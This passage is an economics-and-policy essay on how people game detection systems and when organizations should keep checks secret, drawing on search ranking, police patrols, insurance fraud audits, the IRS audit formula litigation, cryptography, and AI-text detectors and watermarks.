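Their examples include a search engine that ranks websites. Site owners can make their sites look more relevant than they are, and some are better at this than others. Suppose that before anyone games the ranking, each extra point of apparent relevance predicts one extra point of real relevance, so the search engine gives apparent relevance a weight of 1. Owners respond by making their sites look more relevant, and each point then predicts less. The engine lowers the weight, owners game a little less, and the process might settle at a weight of 0.7, where each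 extra point of apparent relevance predicts 0.7 points of real relevance.

Frankel and Kartik prove that the engine would do better with an even lower weight, say 0.6. It would then use the evidence less than the data seem to justify, but the evidence would be more reliable because owners would have less reason to game it.

The improvement can be modest. Suppose skill at gaming is unrelated to real relevance and varies just enough to make 0.7 the settling point. With a weight of w, the average squared error, compared with ignoring the evidence entirely, is about

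(1 − w)² + 0.875w⁴

This gives 87% for a weight of 1, 30% for 0.7 and 27% for 0.6. Almost all of the gain comes from taking gaming into account at all.

The search engine's operator also has to keep its promise to use a weight of 0.6. At that weight, each point of apparent relevance predicts about 0.76 points of real relevance, so the operator will be tempted to raise the weight. If site owners expect this, they will go back to gaming. Competition can make such promises impossible. Frankel and Kartik note that a bank that deliberately underuses credit data puts itself at a disadvantage against other banks, so getting the more accurate result might take government intervention.

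A school can commit itself more easily. It could write into its rules that a flag from an AI-text detector justifies a conversation about the essay but never a penalty. Students would then have less reason to pay for a rewriting service, and the flags would be more informative.

### Announcing where the checks are

An organization can also choose whether to reveal which cases it will check. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares this choice to placing police along a road. An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test* (2004), concludes that police should hide their locations when there are many officers or when the fine is high compared with the benefit of speeding.

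Suppose a driver gains $10 for each mile he speeds, and a patrol fines him $100 if he speeds through its mile. With 20 patrols hidden along 100 miles, speeding costs him an average of $20 a mile in fines, so he obeys the limit everywhere. With only five, it costs him $5 a mile, so he speeds everywhere. The police should then announce the five locations, because he would slow down there.

They could do even better by announcing only the general area. If they say that all five patrols are somewhere in a particular 49-mile stretch, speeding there costs an average of $10.20 a mile, and the driver obeys the limit the whole way.

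| Patrols | Miles obeyed if locations are secret | If exact locations are public | If only the area is public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 20 | 100 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 49 |

*A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that random bursts of intense enforcement can be part of the best strategy for reducing crime. This may help explain why police sometimes concentrate on one place or period.

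A fact-checking group that can investigate only a few political claims faces the same problem as the police with five patrols. If it hides its plans, each lie is so unlikely to be checked that politicians can ignore the risk. It might do more good by announcing that it will investigate many claims about unemployment over the next month, without saying which ones. Politicians could still lie about other topics with little risk of being checked.

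Secrecy about how often checks succeed can also deter people. In *The fog of fraud*, Lang and Wambach (2013) observe that most insurance companies publish little about how much fraud they detect, although earlier theory recommended announcing a thorough auditing policy. They argue that this is because some people are ambiguity-averse, meaning they dislike unknown odds more than known ones.

Suppose a false claim gains a claimant $2,000 if it succeeds and costs him $8,000 if the insurer detects it. Cheating pays on average if the chance of detection is below 20%. An insurer that detects 15% of false claims would encourage fraud by saying so. If it says nothing, a claimant might think the chance is anywhere from 5% to 30%. If he plans for the worst case, 30%, he expects to lose $1,000 and stays honest. An insurer that detects 25% of false claims has less reason to keep its rate secret, since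 the true figure is enough to deter him.

Saying nothing about detection deters only people who fear the unknown. A claimant who assumes he is cleverer than the insurer may guess that his chance of being caught is 5% and cheat. Silence also harms honest customers, because they cannot learn how often the insurer wrongly accuses people like them.

### The secret formula for American tax audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) has published its general method for choosing which tax returns to audit, but has kept the formula secret for decades. The formula gives each return a score, known as DIF, that ranks returns by how likely an audit is to change the tax bill substantially. According to an IRS research paper from the 1980s, the agency audits a random sample of returns in depth, uses the results to develop the formula, and then audits as many of the highest-scoring returns as it has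 staff for. In legal advice from 2019, the IRS said it would withhold even the score of a single return.

Susan and Philip Long spent years trying to get the data behind the formula. Congress changed the law in 1981 with their two lawsuits in mind, according to the federal appeals court decision in *Long v. IRS* (9th Cir. 1984). The Internal Revenue Code still lets the IRS withhold its standards for selecting returns, and the data behind them, if disclosure would "seriously impair" tax enforcement.

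In 1984 the court refused to take the agency's word that disclosure would do such harm. It ruled that the agency had to prove its case and that a judge had to examine the question independently, in private if necessary. But in *Long v. Internal Revenue Service* (1989), after 14 years of litigation, the Ninth Circuit let the agency withhold the data it had used to develop the formulas. A lower court had found that even part of the data could give people enough insight into the formulas to risk serious harm. By then the agency had released its statistical tables and some of its older data.

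The break-even rule supports the agency's position. Releasing the audit formula would not let anyone else audit tax returns, so coverage would stay the same, and the agency would catch fewer cheats if they adapted at all. A published detector of fake videos, by contrast, lets millions of people check videos that nobody was checking.

Releasing the detection method might still help honest taxpayers. Someone who learned that his large travel expenses looked suspicious could attach the receipts, which would be easy for him but risky for a cheat. But he might instead give up a legitimate deduction to avoid an audit.

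The courts accepted that disclosing the formula was risky, but they had no measurement of how much tax it would cost. The IRS is unusually well placed to measure this because it can audit returns at random. It could publish the formula for one type of small business and keep it secret for another. Random audits of both types, before and after publication, would show whether owners who knew the formula cheated more and whether the formula caught fewer of them. Random audits would stay useful even if everyone knew about them, because nothing a taxpayer writes on his return can lower his chance of being picked.

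Secrecy doesn't guarantee that a formula is good. In 2020, the Treasury's inspector general for tax administration, TIGTA, examined 1,142 returns with combined losses of at least $100,000. Audits of these returns produced an average of $53,183 in additional assessments, a higher average than for seven of the ten strategies that the small-business division used for its field audits. Other projects had also found that auditing such returns was more productive than auditing those chosen by the DIF score, but the division still used DIF for most of its selections.

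The value of secrecy may also change with the number of auditors. Audits brought in $3.5 billion less in fiscal 2025 as the IRS lost thousands of auditors and other staff, according to CBS News' *IRS audit revenue plunged following workforce reductions, Treasury watchdog finds*. If audits become too rare to deter cheating on all kinds of return, Lazear's argument suggests that the IRS should announce which kinds it will concentrate on, which it could do without revealing the formula.

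### Why security experts favor openness

Computer security experts often distrust secrecy of this kind. In 1883, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learns exactly how it works. Only the key, which users can easily change, should have to be secret. Modern cryptographers publish their methods so that other experts can find flaws before an enemy does.

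*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (Swire, 2004) asks when openness improves security. When he announced the paper, Swire contrasted computer experts' view that there is no security through obscurity with the military saying "loose lips sink ships". His model includes how much an attacker learns from each attack, according to the summary in *Swire on Disclosure* on the Shostack + Friends Blog. An attacker can often test a program thousands of times and learn something from every failure, so hiding how it works may not protect it for long. Secrecy helps eavesdroppers a great deal, because their target usually gets no sign that anyone is listening.

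By this reasoning, secrecy does little to protect a spam filter that anyone can test through an email account. It protects the tax formula much more, because a taxpayer files once a year and usually learns only whether he was audited.

The argument from cryptography doesn't apply well to most lie detectors. If someone steals a key, its owner can replace it in seconds, and there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible 128-bit keys. If liars learn that they give themselves away by telling stories with too few complications, investigators have to find another difference between liars and honest people, and there may not be one that is as reliable.

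Some detectors have something like a key, such as the evidence that an interviewer holds back or the secret key behind a watermark. Both can be replaced, because the next case has different evidence and an AI company can generate a new watermark key. A spam filter that is retrained every day is in between, because its owner can replace what it has learned only as fast as new examples arrive.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publishing a software flaw often helps defenders because somebody can fix it. They warn that people can't assume the same about AI research, where whether publishing helps defenders depends partly on whether adequate defenses are possible and whether others would discover the same thing independently.

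Publishing a detection method does little extra harm if deceivers would work it out anyway, as spammers did with secret filters, but it can do lasting harm if they wouldn't have and investigators have nothing to replace it with. A researcher who finds that a detector is easy to evade must also decide whether to publish. Publishing the weakness helps if the detector's owner can fix it. If the owner can't, publishing may still help by warning people to stop relying on the detector, but it also shows deceivers how to exploit everyone who doesn't hear the warning.

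### Who can test a secret detector?

Outsiders also cannot examine a secret detector. Its owner may not know about its mistakes, or may want to keep them hidden. Swire argues in *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* that the incentives to disclose depend on more than the effect on security. A company that says it hides its detector from fraudsters may also be hiding it from competitors, or from customers who would be disappointed by its accuracy.

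A detection method can be kept secret from the public and still be checked by others. TIGTA could compare the audit formula with other ways of choosing returns, and the court in 1984 expected judges to examine confidential evidence in private. The owner of a detector could likewise let independent testers measure its error rates on new cases and publish the results.

Such testing works only if somebody does it. Cohn (2026), in *IRS's AI risk management needs to be improved*, reports that the IRS now uses AI for hundreds of purposes and has not yet assessed the risks of some of them. The agency is also piloting an AI agent for the later stages of possible fraud cases, after other software has flagged a return. Thornhill (2026), in *The IRS says an AI agent will “build a case”*, asks what records the agency must keep so that a taxpayer can find out what the agent left out.

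How much an accused person needs to know about a detector depends on what its verdict leads to. A taxpayer who is audited because of his DIF score can clear himself with receipts, even if he never learns the score, because the auditor has to find an error before raising his tax. A student who fails a course because a secret detector flagged her essay has no similar chance to clear herself unless the school looks at her drafts or asks her about the work. Otherwise, the verdict is the only evidence against her, and she can't challenge it without knowing how the detector reached it or how often it is wrong.
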